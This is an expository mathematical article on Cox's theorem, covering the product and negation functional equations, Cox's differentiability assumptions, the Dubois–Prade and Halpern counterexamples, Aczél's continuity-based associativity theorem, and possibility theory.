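# Cox's theorem with weaker assumptions: continuity, Aczél's generalisation and non-numerical belief scales

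## Cox's theorem and the conditions it rests on

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability theory. It states that any system of degrees of belief that meets a few simple conditions can be rescaled into ordinary probability, much as Fahrenheit temperatures can be converted to Celsius. A degree of belief is how strongly a reasoner should hold a claim to be true on given evidence. The physicist Richard T. Cox published the theorem in 1946 and set it out at greater length in a short book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961).

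Cox's theorem matters most to people who want to apply probability to single cases. Frequentists reserve the word for long-run frequencies, such as the share of sixes in many throws of a die, and on that view it is unclear why rules about frequencies should govern how far to trust one witness. Van Horn's (2003) tutorial, *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, presents the theorem as an answer, because it derives the same rules from properties one might want in any system of plausible reasoning, without referring to frequencies.

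The strength of that reply depends on what "a few simple demands" includes. Cox's proof used calculus, so he had to assume differentiable functions, and later authors have looked for proofs with weaker assumptions.

### Two demands on degrees of belief

An event is a subset of a set W of possible outcomes. If W is the six faces of a die, the event "the number is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. For every pair of events V and U, provided U contains at least one outcome, a belief function assigns a number Bel(V|U), the degree to which someone who takes U as given should believe V. This notation comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, whose paper *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) reopened the question of which assumptions the theorem needs. Cox wrote about propositions instead of events, but either formulation can be translated into the other.

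Cox asked two things of Bel. One is that belief in "not V" should depend only on belief in V. In symbols, there is a negation function S such that

Bel(not V|U) = S(Bel(V|U)).

The other is that belief in "V and V'" should depend only on how strongly one believes V, and how strongly one would believe V' on learning V. So there is a product function F such that

Bel(V and V'|U) = F(Bel(V'|V and U), Bel(V|U)),

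whenever V and U can hold together.

Ordinary probability meets both demands, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. For a roll of a fair die, let V be "the number is above two" and V' be "the number is even". Belief in V is 2/3, and belief in "not V", the faces 1 and 2, is 1/3, which is 1 − 2/3. Two of the four faces above two are even, so belief in V' given V is 1/2. The product 1/2 · 2/3 is 1/3, which is the correct belief in "above two and even" because 4 and 6 are two of the six faces.

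The same die shows why F has to take a conditional belief as one of its arguments. If we replace "even" with "above three", the separate beliefs are still 2/3 and 1/2. But both events now happen on 4, 5 and 6, so belief in the conjunction is 1/2 instead of 1/3. No function of the two separate beliefs alone can return both values. The conditional belief changes from 1/2 to 3/4, and 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2.

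Cox argued for the product demand using examples other than games of chance. In his *Travels*, Sir John Maundeville claims that Noah's Ark is still visible on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To believe this on Maundeville's word, one must think it probable that he wrote from memory rather than imagination, then, assuming that he did, that his memory was sound, and so on. A long bank statement is less likely to balance than a short one for the same reason.

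Intuition does not quite settle the form of F, though. Van Horn considered the possible combinations of four obvious inputs (belief in each event alone, and in each given the other). He eliminated five of the nine substantively different combinations, but admitted that he had no fully compelling reason to choose among the remaining four. He chose the one with the fewest inputs, which is Cox's.

The requirement on negation has drawn more serious opposition. Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of belief functions, would let someone with no evidence about whether there is life near the star Sirius give a low degree of belief both to "there is life" and to "there is none". If belief in a claim's negation is a decreasing function of belief in the claim, low belief in one forces high belief in the other. Shafer's theory therefore needs two numbers for each claim, one for belief and one for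 doubt, and anyone who finds that natural will reject this premise of Cox's theorem.

Some versions of the theorem, including one by the mathematician János Aczél, replace S with a sum function G. When V and V' are mutually exclusive, G gives the belief in "V or V'" from the separate beliefs in V and V'.

### What the theorem concludes

Suppose Bel meets both demands, together with further conditions of the kinds described below. Then there is a strictly increasing, continuous function g that rescales the degrees of belief so that they become probabilities. Write p(V|U) for g(Bel(V|U)). The rescaled values run from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain, and they obey

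p(not V|U) = 1 − p(V|U)

p(V and V'|U) = p(V'|V and U) · p(V|U).

The usual addition rule follows, because "V or V'" is the same claim as "not both not-V and not-V'".

The theorem concludes that Bel can be rescaled into a probability, though Bel itself may not look like one. Cox thought this harmless, since the pitch of a stairway can likewise be measured as an angle or as the ratio of rise to run without changing how steep the stairs are. Rescaling relabels the degrees of belief, keeps their order and loses no information.

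The product rule leaves some of that freedom. Suppose a reasoner squares every probability. In the die example, belief in "above two" becomes 4/9, belief in "even" given "above two" becomes 1/4, and belief in the conjunction becomes 1/9. Since 1/4 · 4/9 = 1/9, the product rule still holds. It also holds for any other positive power, and under the theorem's conditions the choice of power is the only freedom left. This is what "up to a constant exponent" means in a recent statement of the theorem, in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026).

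Squaring does break the simple negation rule, since 4/9 and 1/9 do not add up to 1, although their square roots do. In general, Cox found that some power r of the scale satisfies x^r + S(x)^r = 1, and he set r to 1 by convention. Van Horn explained how to find r. It is the power that sends to 1/2 the degree of belief that S leaves unchanged, which is the one held when a claim and its negation are equally plausible. On the squared scale the unchanged value is 1/4, and its square root is 1/2.

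Cox's theorem does not determine which probabilities a reasoner should assign. Two reasoners can satisfy it even if one gives rolling a six a probability of 1/6 and the other, who suspects a loaded die, gives it 1/2.

### Why the two demands are not enough

The theorem would be false if it only required S and F to exist. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade showed this in 1990 with a belief function for which S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. For example, the same two functions work for a crude reasoner about the die, who assigns belief 0 to events that the evidence rules out, 1 to events that it guarantees, and 1/2 to all others.

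Both demands are met. If an event is undecided, so is its negation, and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If V is undecided, and V' would still be undecided after learning V, then "V and V'" is also undecided, and the smaller of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/2. The cases with 0 and 1 work the same way.

Yet no rescaling turns these beliefs into probabilities. Suppose a rescaling replaces 1/2 with q. "Above two" and "above two and even" are both undecided, and so is "even" given "above two". The product rule therefore requires q · q = q, so q must be 0 or 1. But the negation rule requires q = 1 − q, so q must be 1/2.

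Every proof of the theorem therefore adds assumptions, and each is a premise in the argument that rational belief must be probability. A reader who doubts one of these premises has no reason, from this argument at least, to accept the conclusion, and a proof with weaker premises leaves less to doubt. Brief citations of the theorem can obscure this. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, sums up the conditions as "basic coherence requirements", a phrase that hardly fits the assumption that a function is twice differentiable.

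Colyvan (2004), in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, examined the theorem's logical assumptions and concluded that it does not support the claim that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. Norton, in *Not Bayes*, objects to all such proofs because a deduction needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion, so any proof that belief must be probability has already assumed as much. That is true of every valid deduction, including those in geometry, but a proof can still persuade if its premises are easier to accept than its conclusion. For Cox's theorem, one has to check this condition by condition.

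### Four kinds of extra condition

**Conditions on the functions** specify how smoothly F and S behave. A function is continuous if it never jumps, so that a small enough change in its arguments changes the result by as little as one likes. It is differentiable if it also has a definite slope at every point, and twice differentiable if the slope itself has a definite rate of change. Every differentiable function is continuous, but some continuous functions are not differentiable. For example, "the smaller of x and y" is continuous but has a crease wherever x and y are equal. Here, a function of two arguments is strictly increasing if raising either argument raises the result whenever the other is above the bottom value.

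In 1946 Cox assumed that F and S are twice differentiable and that the second derivatives of F are continuous. Jeff Paris's rigorous 1994 proof requires only that F be continuous and strictly increasing and that S be decreasing, but it adds a condition on events. Both sets of assumptions exclude the crude reasoner's F.

It would be odd for belief in "V and V'" to jump when V becomes very slightly more plausible, which is a fair case for continuity. Strict increase is more contentious. Van Horn reported that many people find it intuitive that the conjunction must become more plausible when one part does, while others grant only that it must not become less plausible.

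The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who made the theorem central to his account of probability in *Plausible Reasoning* and the chapter after it, called assuming differentiability "a very innocuous step" because he would have rejected a theory that led to non-differentiable functions. Dupré and Tipler (2006), in *The Cox Theorem*, replied that neither Cox nor Jaynes had ever justified the assumption "except by hand waving". Their objection is stronger, since Jaynes described what he would have done but gave no reason why a reasoner with a non-differentiable F is irrational.

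**Conditions on the scale** concern the values that degrees of belief may take. Cox took them to be real numbers, which imposes several conditions at once. One is that the values are totally ordered, meaning that any two can be compared. In a follow-up note, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern called this a strong assumption because it excludes a reasoner who finds two events incomparable.

The real numbers also have no gaps, unlike the rational numbers. For example, if the conjunction of two equally plausible steps has belief 1/2, each step must have belief 1/√2, which is irrational.

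Finally, a scale is Archimedean if combining any value short of certainty with itself enough times gives a value below any given value above impossibility. With ordinary multiplication, the product of twenty-two 0.9s is less than 0.1. The crude reasoner's scale is not Archimedean, because combining 1/2 with itself always gives 1/2. In 1988 Romas Aleliunas proved a theorem for scales that need not consist of numbers, and he had to assume these properties separately.

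**Conditions on the events** concern how many degrees of belief actually occur. Cox's proof needs F to be associative, which means that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). The argument for this uses a chain of nested events. For the die, take "any face", "above two", "above three" and "six". The beliefs in the last three events, each conditional on the event before it, are z = 2/3, y = 3/4 and x = 1/3. One can compute belief in a six as either F(x, F(y, z)) or F(F(x, y), z), and both must give the same answer, here 1/6. Three values that occur along such a chain form a constrained triple, and the belief rules force F to be associative only on such triples.

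A fair die yields only thirteen degrees of belief, ranging from 0 to 1 and including fractions such as 1/6 and 2/5, so the rules constrain F at only finitely many points. Halpern built a belief function on twelve outcomes for which no associative F exists.

Paris fixed this gap by requiring the constrained triples to be dense, meaning that some constrained triple comes as close as one likes to any three values between 0 and 1. Two continuous functions that agree on a dense set agree everywhere, so associativity then extends from the constrained triples to the whole range. However, no finite set of outcomes can satisfy this condition, and Halpern did not find it natural or reasonable, since many practical problems are finite.

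**Conditions on the family of permitted belief functions** determine whether F and S must work for one belief function or many. The thirteen values are those of a fair die, and a loaded die has different ones. If a single F must work for every die and every other subject, it is constrained at far more triples than any one die provides. Van Horn defended density on these grounds, arguing that a logic that applied to only one small problem would be of little use, and that a general one must handle whatever degrees of belief different states of information produce. Someone who wants a theory of a single finite problem with fixed evidence need not accept that premise.

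## Cox's 1946 proof and where it uses derivatives

Cox (1946), in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, used calculus to find both the product function F and the negation function S. In each case, a fact of logic gives an equation that the unknown function must satisfy, and Cox differentiated that equation until he had a differential equation with a small family of solutions. Jaynes reworked the proof in *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), using a shorter derivation of F from Cox's 1961 book and his own derivation of S.

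### The equation for F

Cox's example in this paper is a runner. How likely he is to run to a distant place and back without stopping depends on how likely he is to get there and how likely he is to get back given that he has run there. Adding a third leg gives a chain of beliefs like the one for the die. Here z, y and x are the beliefs that he completes the first, second and third legs, each given the legs before it.

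Whether one groups the first two legs together or the last two, belief in the whole run must come out the same, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

This is the associativity equation. Niels Henrik Abel studied it in 1826, and by 1966 Aczél had listed 98 works that discuss it. Cox required it to hold for all x, y and z, although the argument about the runner yields it only for constrained triples.

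### Solving it with second derivatives

Write F₁(x, y) for the rate at which F changes when its first argument changes and the second stays fixed, and F₂(x, y) for the rate when the second changes and the first stays fixed. Abbreviate F(x, y) as u and F(y, z) as v, so that the associativity equation reads F(u, z) = F(x, v). Differentiating with respect to x, and then separately with respect to y, gives

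F₁(u, z) F₁(x, y) = F₁(x, v)

F₁(u, z) F₂(x, y) = F₂(x, v) F₁(y, z).

Divide the lower equation by the upper one, and let G stand for the ratio F₂/F₁. The unwanted factor F₁(u, z) cancels, leaving

G(x, y) = G(x, v) F₁(y, z).

Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) turns this into

G(x, y) G(y, z) = G(x, v) F₂(y, z).

The next step uses the second derivatives of F. Differentiating the equation for G(x, y) with respect to z gives the same right-hand side as differentiating the equation for G(x, y) G(y, z) with respect to y, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter when the second derivatives of F are continuous. But G(x, y) does not depend on z, so its derivative with respect to z is zero. The derivative of G(x, y) G(y, z) with respect to y is therefore also zero, so the product does not depend on y.

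Ordinary multiplication shows how that can happen. There F₁(x, y) = y and F₂(x, y) = x, so G(x, y) = x/y, and (x/y)(y/z) = x/z. In general y drops out only if

G(x, y) = r H(x)/H(y)

for some constant r and some function H of one variable. Putting this back into the two equations for G gives F₁(y, z) = H(v)/H(y) and F₂(y, z) = r H(v)/H(z). Since v is F(y, z), a small change in v is F₁ times the change in y plus F₂ times the change in z, and so

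dv/H(v) = dy/H(y) + r dz/H(z).

Each term now contains a single variable, and one can integrate it. Define f by letting ln f(x) be the integral of 1/H(x). The result is C f(F(y, z)) = f(y) f(z)^r, where C comes from the constant of integration. If we apply this formula to the two sides of the associativity equation, f(z) appears with the power r² on one side and r on the other. So r is 1 (if it were 0, F would ignore its second argument), and

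C f(F(x, y)) = f(x) f(y).

After the rescaling f, the product function is multiplication.

In 1946 Cox reached the same result by a longer derivation. His appendix has three equations in the first derivatives of F and four more in the second derivatives, and he eliminated terms until only the ratio F₁/F₂ was left.

The constant C is the rescaled value of certainty. If both claims in the conjunction are V, then "V and V" is just V, so the formula reduces to C = f(Bel(V|V and U)), and V is certain given V. Cox set C to 1, but noted that someone who says "one chance in a hundred" is using a scale on which certainty is 100. He also treated the choice of f as a convention. One could instead choose labels that add where probabilities multiply, and Cox compared the relation between such labels and ordinary probabilities to that between entropy and thermodynamic probability in physics.

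Halpern pointed out that once F is associative everywhere and has continuous second derivatives, calculus alone shows that it is rescaled multiplication. The rule connecting F to Bel is needed only earlier, in the argument about grouping. Assuming associativity for all numbers between 0 and 1 therefore means assuming most of the product rule. Halpern thought that Cox's explicit assumption made the theorem no easier to accept, and that "if anything, it makes matters worse".

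### The equations for S

From here on Cox uses the rescaled values, on which belief in a conjunction is an ordinary product and certainty is 1. S turns the rescaled belief in a claim into the rescaled belief in its negation. Negating a claim twice gives back the claim, so

S(S(x)) = x.

This restriction is weak, since 1 − x, (1 − x)/(1 + x) and infinitely many other functions satisfy it.

A stronger equation comes from computing one belief in two ways. Jaynes's version is the easier to follow. Take two claims A and B, at least one of which must be true, and let x and y be the beliefs in them on the same evidence. Belief in "A and B" is x times the belief in B given A. The belief in B given A is S applied to the belief in "not B" given A, which by the product rule is the belief in "A and not B" divided by x. But if B is false then A must be true, so "A and not B" is the same claim as "not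 B", and the belief in it is S(y). Belief in "A and B" is therefore x S(S(y)/x). With the roles of A and B exchanged, the same belief comes out as y S(S(x)/y), and so

x S(S(y)/x) = y S(S(x)/y).

Cox reached this equation by comparing two expressions for the belief in one claim given the negation of another.

For a fair die, let A be "above two" and B be "below six", with probabilities x = 2/3 and y = 5/6. Every face satisfies at least one of A and B. If S(x) = 1 − x, the left side is 2/3 · (1 − 1/4) and the right side is 5/6 · (1 − 2/5). Both equal 1/2, the correct probability of rolling a three, four or five. If instead S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), the left side is about 0.507 and the right side about 0.511, so this function fails the equation even though it passes the double-negation test. Jaynes noticed that the equation already implies that test. If y = 1, then S(y) = 0, so the left side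 becomes x and the right side becomes S(S(x)).

To solve the equation, Cox abbreviated S(y)/x as u and S(x)/y as v, and differentiated with respect to x, with respect to y, and with respect to both. Together with the original, that makes four equations:

x S(u) = y S(v)

S(u) − u S′(u) = S′(v) S′(x)

S(v) − v S′(v) = S′(u) S′(y)

u S″(u) S′(y)/x = v S″(v) S′(x)/y.

Here S′ and S″ are the first and second derivatives of S. S″ occurs only in the equation that comes from differentiating twice, and Cox assumed that S is twice differentiable in order to have that equation. Multiplying it by the original one removes the stray x and y, and the remaining two equations then eliminate S′(x) and S′(y). What is left is

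u S″(u) S(u) / ([u S′(u) − S(u)] S′(u)) = v S″(v) S(v) / ([v S′(v) − S(v)] S′(v)).

The left side depends only on u and the right side is the same expression in v. Since u and v can vary independently, both sides must equal a constant, k. That gives a differential equation for S alone,

S″/S′ = k (S′/S − 1/u).

Integrating once gives S′ = A (S/u)^k. Integrating again gives S^m = A u^m + B, where m = 1 − k and A and B are constants. Substituting this into x S(S(y)/x) = y S(S(x)/y) shows that B = A², and double negation then requires A = −1. So

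S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m).

The power m is the free exponent of the scale, and Cox's convention of setting it to 1 turns S into 1 − x.

Jaynes solved the same equation by looking at beliefs close to certainty. If a claim falls short of certainty by a small amount δ, how does the belief in its negation shrink as δ goes to 0? He took y to be barely larger than S(x), which brings both S(y)/x and S(x)/y close to 1, and compared the two sides. They can agree for every x only if S(1 − δ) shrinks like a fixed power of δ, and that power is 1/m. The comparison also yields a differential equation,

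S^(m−1) dS + x^(m−1) dx = 0,

whose solution with S(0) = 1 is Cox's formula. This equation contains the slope of S but no second derivative, so even within calculus Cox's assumption about S was more than the result required.

### The monotonicity in Cox's appendix

Cox did not list any requirement that F or S be increasing or decreasing, but Van Horn found that the proof in the 1946 appendix relies on such an assumption for both. The derivation for S divides by S′, so S′ must never be zero. A continuous derivative that is never zero cannot change sign, so S is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. The derivation for F likewise divides by F₁ and F₂, and Van Horn concluded that F must be strictly increasing in both arguments or strictly decreasing in both, except at the bottom value.

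F cannot be strictly decreasing in both arguments. If it were, raising x would lower F(x, y) and so raise F(F(x, y), z), but it would lower F(x, F(y, z)). The two expressions must stay equal, so this is impossible. Cox's proof therefore assumes that F is strictly increasing, which Jaynes states explicitly as a requirement of common sense.

Smoothness cannot replace this condition. The function F(x, y) = x has derivatives of every order and is associative, since both groupings of x, y and z give x. But no rescaling turns it into multiplication, because it ignores its second argument. A constant F is another such case, which Jaynes explicitly excludes because it does not increase. So Halpern's observation holds only with the added condition that F₁ and F₂ are not zero.

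Paris assumed that F is continuous and strictly increasing. Cox's proof already used strict increase as well as smoothness, so Paris's conditions on F are weaker. Cox's divisions also rule out F(x, y) = min(x, y), which is constant in one argument wherever x and y differ.

### A scale with a kink

Is differentiability needed for the conclusion, or only for this proof of it? Suppose a reasoner's degrees of belief are probabilities under other labels, and that the following function φ turns the labels back into probabilities:

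φ(x) = x/2 for x up to 1/2

φ(x) = (3x − 1)/2 for x above 1/2.

The two pieces meet at x = 1/2, where both give 1/4, so the function is continuous. It rises all the way from 0 to 1 and has a kink at 1/2, where its slope jumps from 1/2 to 3/2. Converting two beliefs to probabilities, multiplying them and converting the product back gives the belief in a conjunction, so F(x, y) is the label whose probability is φ(x)φ(y).

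If x = y = 3/4, then φ(x) = φ(y) = 5/8, so the conjunction has probability 25/64. That is above 1/4, so the upper piece of φ applies, and solving (3t − 1)/2 = 25/64 gives F(3/4, 3/4) = t = 19/32.

Cox's proof cannot start with this F, because F is not differentiable everywhere. With one argument fixed at 3/4, F rises with slope 5/8 as the other argument goes from 0 to 1/2, then with slope 15/8 until that argument reaches 3/5, where F itself equals 1/2, and then with slope 5/8 again. F therefore lacks even a first derivative in that argument at 1/2 and 3/5.

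The theorem's conclusion still holds. F is associative, since both groupings amount to multiplying the same three probabilities, and φ is the required continuous, strictly increasing rescaling. In Cox's notation φ is f, and H, which is φ divided by its slope, jumps from 1/2 to 1/6 at the kink. Integrating 1/H across that jump still gives back φ, so the last step of the derivation would still work, but the earlier differentiation fails.

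On the reasoner's own labels, the negation function also has kinks, at 1/2 and 5/6. But Cox's assumption about S applies to the rescaled values, where S is 1 − x. No example of this kind could violate the assumption between 0 and 1, because every function of the form (1 − x^m)^(1/m) is smooth there. Cox assumed that S is twice differentiable, although this follows from the theorem. He also assumed that F is twice differentiable, which does not follow from the theorem and excludes some reasoners whose beliefs are probabilities in every respect except the numbers used to label them.

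That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Cox's own view that the choice of scale is arbitrary. If the choice is arbitrary, the kinked labels are as good as the smooth ones, and no condition that separates them can be a condition on rational belief. Jaynes disliked non-differentiable functions, but he described his own rescaling function as positive, continuous and monotonic and "otherwise arbitrary", and φ fits that description.

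Assuming that second derivatives exist also fits poorly with what Cox wanted from a foundation. He had complained that the axioms in John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* were too complicated to serve as starting points, as if Euclid had put the theorem of Pythagoras among his axioms. The assumption appeals no more directly to common sense than Keynes's axioms did, although it makes the proof shorter. Jaynes knew that Aczél had solved the associativity equation without it, but Aczél's proof fills eleven pages, and Jaynes printed Cox's instead.

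## The product rule from continuity and strict increase

Aczél's proof, which Jaynes found too long to print, does not use derivatives. It assumes only that F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, and it reaches Cox's conclusion that F is multiplication after a rescaling. It therefore applies to the reasoner with the kinked labels, whereas Cox's proof does not.

### Aczél's theorem

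Let the scale be the numbers above 0 and up to 1, where 1 stands for certainty. Suppose that F combines any two of these values into a third, and that F is continuous, strictly increasing in both arguments and associative. Then there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g such that

g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y)

for all x and y on the scale. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. If w(x) = exp(g(x)), then

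w(F(x, y)) = w(x) w(y),

so w does the work of the function that Cox called f. Van Horn obtained the product rule in exactly this way, by citing Aczél's theorem and taking the exponential.

The scale has to leave out the bottom value, 0, because F cannot increase strictly there. A conjunction with an impossible part is itself impossible, however plausible the other part, so F(0, x) = 0 for every x, as Halpern pointed out. More generally, Couceiro and Marichal (2011) showed in *Aczélian n-ary semigroups* that a continuous, strictly increasing, associative function can exist only on an interval that is missing at least one of its endpoints. We can restore the bottom value by setting w(0) = 0, since w(x) tends to 0 as x does.

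Aczél published the theorem in 1948, two years after Cox's paper, in the six-page *Sur les opérations définies pour nombres réels*. His *Lectures on Functional Equations and Their Applications* (1966), which Jaynes and Van Horn cite, gives a more general form with an eleven-page proof. Craigen and Páles's *The associativity equation revisited* (1989) gives a shorter but more technical proof. Aczél's 2004 survey, *The associativity equation re-revisited*, appeared in the proceedings of a conference on Bayesian inference and maximum entropy methods.

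Mathematicians wanted to do without derivatives before Cox's paper. In 1900 David Hilbert asked, in the second part of his fifth problem, how much of what Abel had proved about functional equations remains true without assuming that the functions are differentiable. Aczél surveyed the answers in *The state of the second part of Hilbert's fifth problem* (1989).

One consequence of the theorem is that F must be symmetric, as *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) notes, since g(x) + g(y) is the same sum in either order. Neither of Cox's demands includes symmetry. In the die example, a step with belief 2/3 followed by one with belief 1/2 gives a conjunction with belief 1/3. Symmetry means that a step with belief 1/2 followed by one with belief 2/3 must also give 1/3, in any subject.

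The function g is also unique up to a constant factor. If g turns F into addition, so does 3g, and *Associativity equation revisited* (Candeal, De Miguel and colleagues, 1997) gives a short proof that only constant multiples of g do this. Multiplying g by 3 replaces w by its cube, so the constant factor is the free exponent in Cox's theorem.

An unfamiliar F makes the theorem more concrete. Suppose a reasoner combines beliefs by the rule

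F(x, y) = xy/(x + y − xy).

Two successive steps with belief 1/2 then give a conjunction with belief (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, where a reasoner who multiplies would say 1/4. The rule looks nothing like multiplication, but it becomes simple when one takes reciprocals, because 1/F(x, y) = 1/x + 1/y − 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

(1 − F)/F = (1 − x)/x + (1 − y)/y.

So the function (1 − x)/x turns F into addition. If x were a probability, this would be the odds against the claim. It falls as x rises, and one reverses its sign to get an increasing g. With 2 as the base of the exponential, the rescaling is

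w(x) = 2^(−(1 − x)/x).

The change of scale keeps 1/2 fixed and sends 1/3 to 1/4, so a reasoner who assigns 1/3 on the old scale holds the same belief as one who assigns 1/4 on the new scale.

### How the proof works

The proof is easier for beliefs than in general, because combining a belief with certainty leaves it unchanged: F(x, 1) = F(1, x) = x. Choose any value c strictly between 0 and 1. Imagine a chain of steps, such as the legs of Cox's runner, in which each step has belief c given the steps before it. Let E(n) be the belief in a chain of n steps, so that E(1) = c, E(2) = F(c, c) and E(3) = F(E(2), c). Because F is associative, joining a chain of m steps to a chain of n steps gives

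F(E(m), E(n)) = E(m + n).

For the rule xy/(x + y − xy) with c = 1/2, the beliefs E(1), E(2) and E(3) are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and in general E(n) = 1/(n + 1).

**The chain falls to 0.** Because F is strictly increasing, E(n + 1) = F(E(n), c) is less than F(E(n), 1) = E(n), so the chain falls at every step. If it converged to some L above 0, continuity would give F(L, c) = L. But strict increase makes F(L, c) less than L, so E(n) must eventually drop below every value above 0.

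**Roots exist.** F(x, x) rises continuously from 0 to 1 as x does, so it equals c for some x, and strict increase makes that x unique. Call it E(1/2). In the example it is 2/3, because F(2/3, 2/3) = (4/9)/(8/9) = 1/2. Chains of k equal steps give E(1/k) in the same way, and joining m steps of belief E(1/k) gives E(m/k). These definitions are consistent. For instance, E(2/4) equals E(1/2), because joining two steps of either belief gives c, and only one belief has that property. In the example, E(3/2) = F(1/2, 2/3) = 2/5.

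E now gives a belief for every positive fraction. A value x that is not E(q) for any fraction q still has a definite place among those that are. Let d(x) be the number that separates the fractions q with E(q) above x from those with E(q) below x. In the example, x = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.4142 lies between E(1.41) ≈ 0.4149 and E(1.42) ≈ 0.4132, and d(x) = √2. The number d(x) can be read as the amount of doubt in x, measured in steps of belief c.

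Doubt is additive, meaning that d(F(x, y)) = d(x) + d(y). If q and r are fractions slightly greater than d(x) and d(y) respectively, then E(q) < x and E(r) < y. Because F is strictly increasing, E(q + r) < F(x, y), so d(F(x, y)) is at most q + r. Fractions slightly less than d(x) and d(y) give the opposite bound, and the two bounds together prove the equality.

It remains to check that different beliefs get different amounts of doubt. E(1/k) increases towards 1 as k grows. If it converged to some M below 1, a long enough chain of steps with belief M would fall below c. But M would be at least E(1/k) for every k, and k steps with belief at least E(1/k) never fall below c. Since F is continuous, combining a value with E(1/k) lowers it very little when k is large. The sequence E(1/k), E(2/k), E(3/k), … therefore has a term between any two different beliefs once k is large enough, so their doubts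 differ. Taking g(x) = −d(x), or w(x) = 2^(−d(x)), completes the proof.

According to Candeal and colleagues, Aczél constructed the exponential function, here E, in 1948, while Craigen and Páles worked with its inverse, the logarithm. Couceiro and Marichal's proof follows Craigen and Páles. It compares chains of x with chains of c, so it doesn't need to find roots of c. In the example, two steps of belief 2/3 equal one step of belief 1/2, so the doubt in 2/3 is 1/2.

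Couceiro and Marichal also replace strict increase with a condition that sounds weaker, that F is one-to-one in each argument, so changing one argument while keeping the other fixed always changes the result. A continuous function with this property must strictly increase or strictly decrease in each argument, and F cannot decrease, for the same reason as in Cox's proof.

The argument uses only the order of the beliefs, the function F, and continuity. It never adds, multiplies or divides the beliefs themselves, so the scale need not consist of numbers. Candeal and colleagues prove the theorem for any totally ordered scale that is connected, which means that there is always a third value between any two and that no point is missing from the ordering. If such a scale has a continuous, associative F that is one-to-one in each argument, then its values can be labelled with numbers so that F becomes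 addition. The theorem therefore doesn't need to assume that degrees of belief are numbers, only that any two are comparable and that their ordering is connected.

### Without strict increase

The function min(x, y), the smaller of x and y, meets every condition of the theorem except strict increase. It is continuous and associative, min(x, 1) = x, and raising an argument never lowers the result. The proof fails at its first step because min(c, c) = c, so a chain of any length keeps the value c. Every value is idempotent, meaning that combining it with itself leaves it unchanged. Under multiplication only 0 and 1 are idempotent, which is why the crude reasoner's 1/2 could not be rescaled.

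That reasoner, whose only values are 0, 1/2 and 1, also violates strict increase. It assigns belief 1/2 to both "above two and even" and "above two and above one". Learning "above two" leaves "even" undecided but makes "above one" certain. So the belief in the conjunction stays the same even though the belief in the second statement given the first rises from 1/2 to 1 and the belief in the first is fixed.

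Dubois and Prade noticed that their own 1990 example, which uses the same F and S, has no sum function G. The crude reasoner has none either. It is undecided about "one", "two" and "one or two", so G(1/2, 1/2) would have to be 1/2. It is also undecided about "at most three" and "above three", but one of these is certain to happen, so G(1/2, 1/2) would also have to be 1. Aczél's condition on sums, which does not involve F, therefore excludes both examples.

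Cox's smoothness assumption excludes min too, and a good deal more. Suppose a continuous, associative, non-decreasing F has an idempotent value p strictly between 0 and 1. For any x up to p, continuity provides some t with F(t, p) = x, and then

F(x, p) = F(F(t, p), p) = F(t, F(p, p)) = F(t, p) = x.

For x above p, F(x, p) is at least F(p, p) = p and at most F(1, p) = p. So F(x, p) rises with slope 1 until x reaches p and is flat from there on, which means it does not have even a first derivative in x at that point. Halpern's follow-up note treats min as differentiable, which is right only where x and y differ. Cox's differentiability assumption therefore excluded both harmless kinks in the labels and every reasoner for whom repeating some doubtful step does not lower plausibility. The theorem needs only the second exclusion, as Dupré and Tipler recognised in *The Cox Theorem* when they described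 strict increase as ruling out idempotents other than the two ends of the scale.

Possibility theory is the best-known serious theory of belief that uses min. It gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, with at least one outcome at 1, and the possibility of an event is the largest value among its outcomes. Suppose rain tomorrow has possibility 1, dry cloud 0.6 and clear sky 0.3. Then "no rain" has possibility 0.6. Conditioning on "no rain" raises cloud, the most possible remaining outcome, to 1 and leaves clear sky at 0.3. The belief in "no rain and clear" is then min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.3, which matches the possibility originally given to clear sky.

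However, no function S can always give the possibility of a claim's negation from the possibility of the claim. "Not clear" and "not cloudy" both have possibility 1, because both include rain, but their negations have possibilities 0.3 and 0.6. Possibility theorists therefore give each claim a second number, its necessity, much as Shafer gives each claim a degree of doubt.

Dubois and Prade (1989) connected Cox's framework with possibility measures in *Measure-Free Conditioning, Probability and Non-Monotonic Reasoning*. In *The Reasonableness of Possibility From the Perspective of Cox*, Snow (2001) showed that "linear" possibility measures, in which no two outcomes have the same value, satisfy the equations in Cox's theorem. Van Horn explained that this requires dropping strict increase and applying the negation function to rescaled values, as Cox did in 1946, instead of to the original degrees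 of belief.

The weather example shows how both changes can help. We can replace every possibility below 1 with 0 and leave the 1s unchanged. A conjunction has possibility 1 only when both of its steps do, so the new values obey the product rule. Whatever one takes as given, exactly one remaining outcome has possibility 1, and it belongs to either V or "not V", so their new values add up to 1 and Cox's equations hold. The outcomes need distinct values because if rain and cloud were both at 1, "rain" and "no rain" would both get 1. This construction erases the difference between 0.6 and 0.3, so it is not a rescaling in the sense that Cox's theorem requires.

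When he announced the result on a mailing list, Snow wrote that Cox's theorem justifies subjective probability but "confers no monopoly" of reasonableness on orthodox Bayesian methods. That is correct if the theorem's premises are only the equations, but it does not follow if strict increase is also a premise, because linear possibility measures violate strict increase. Cox's own proof used strict increase without stating it. The disagreement is therefore about whether a reasonable person could use min.

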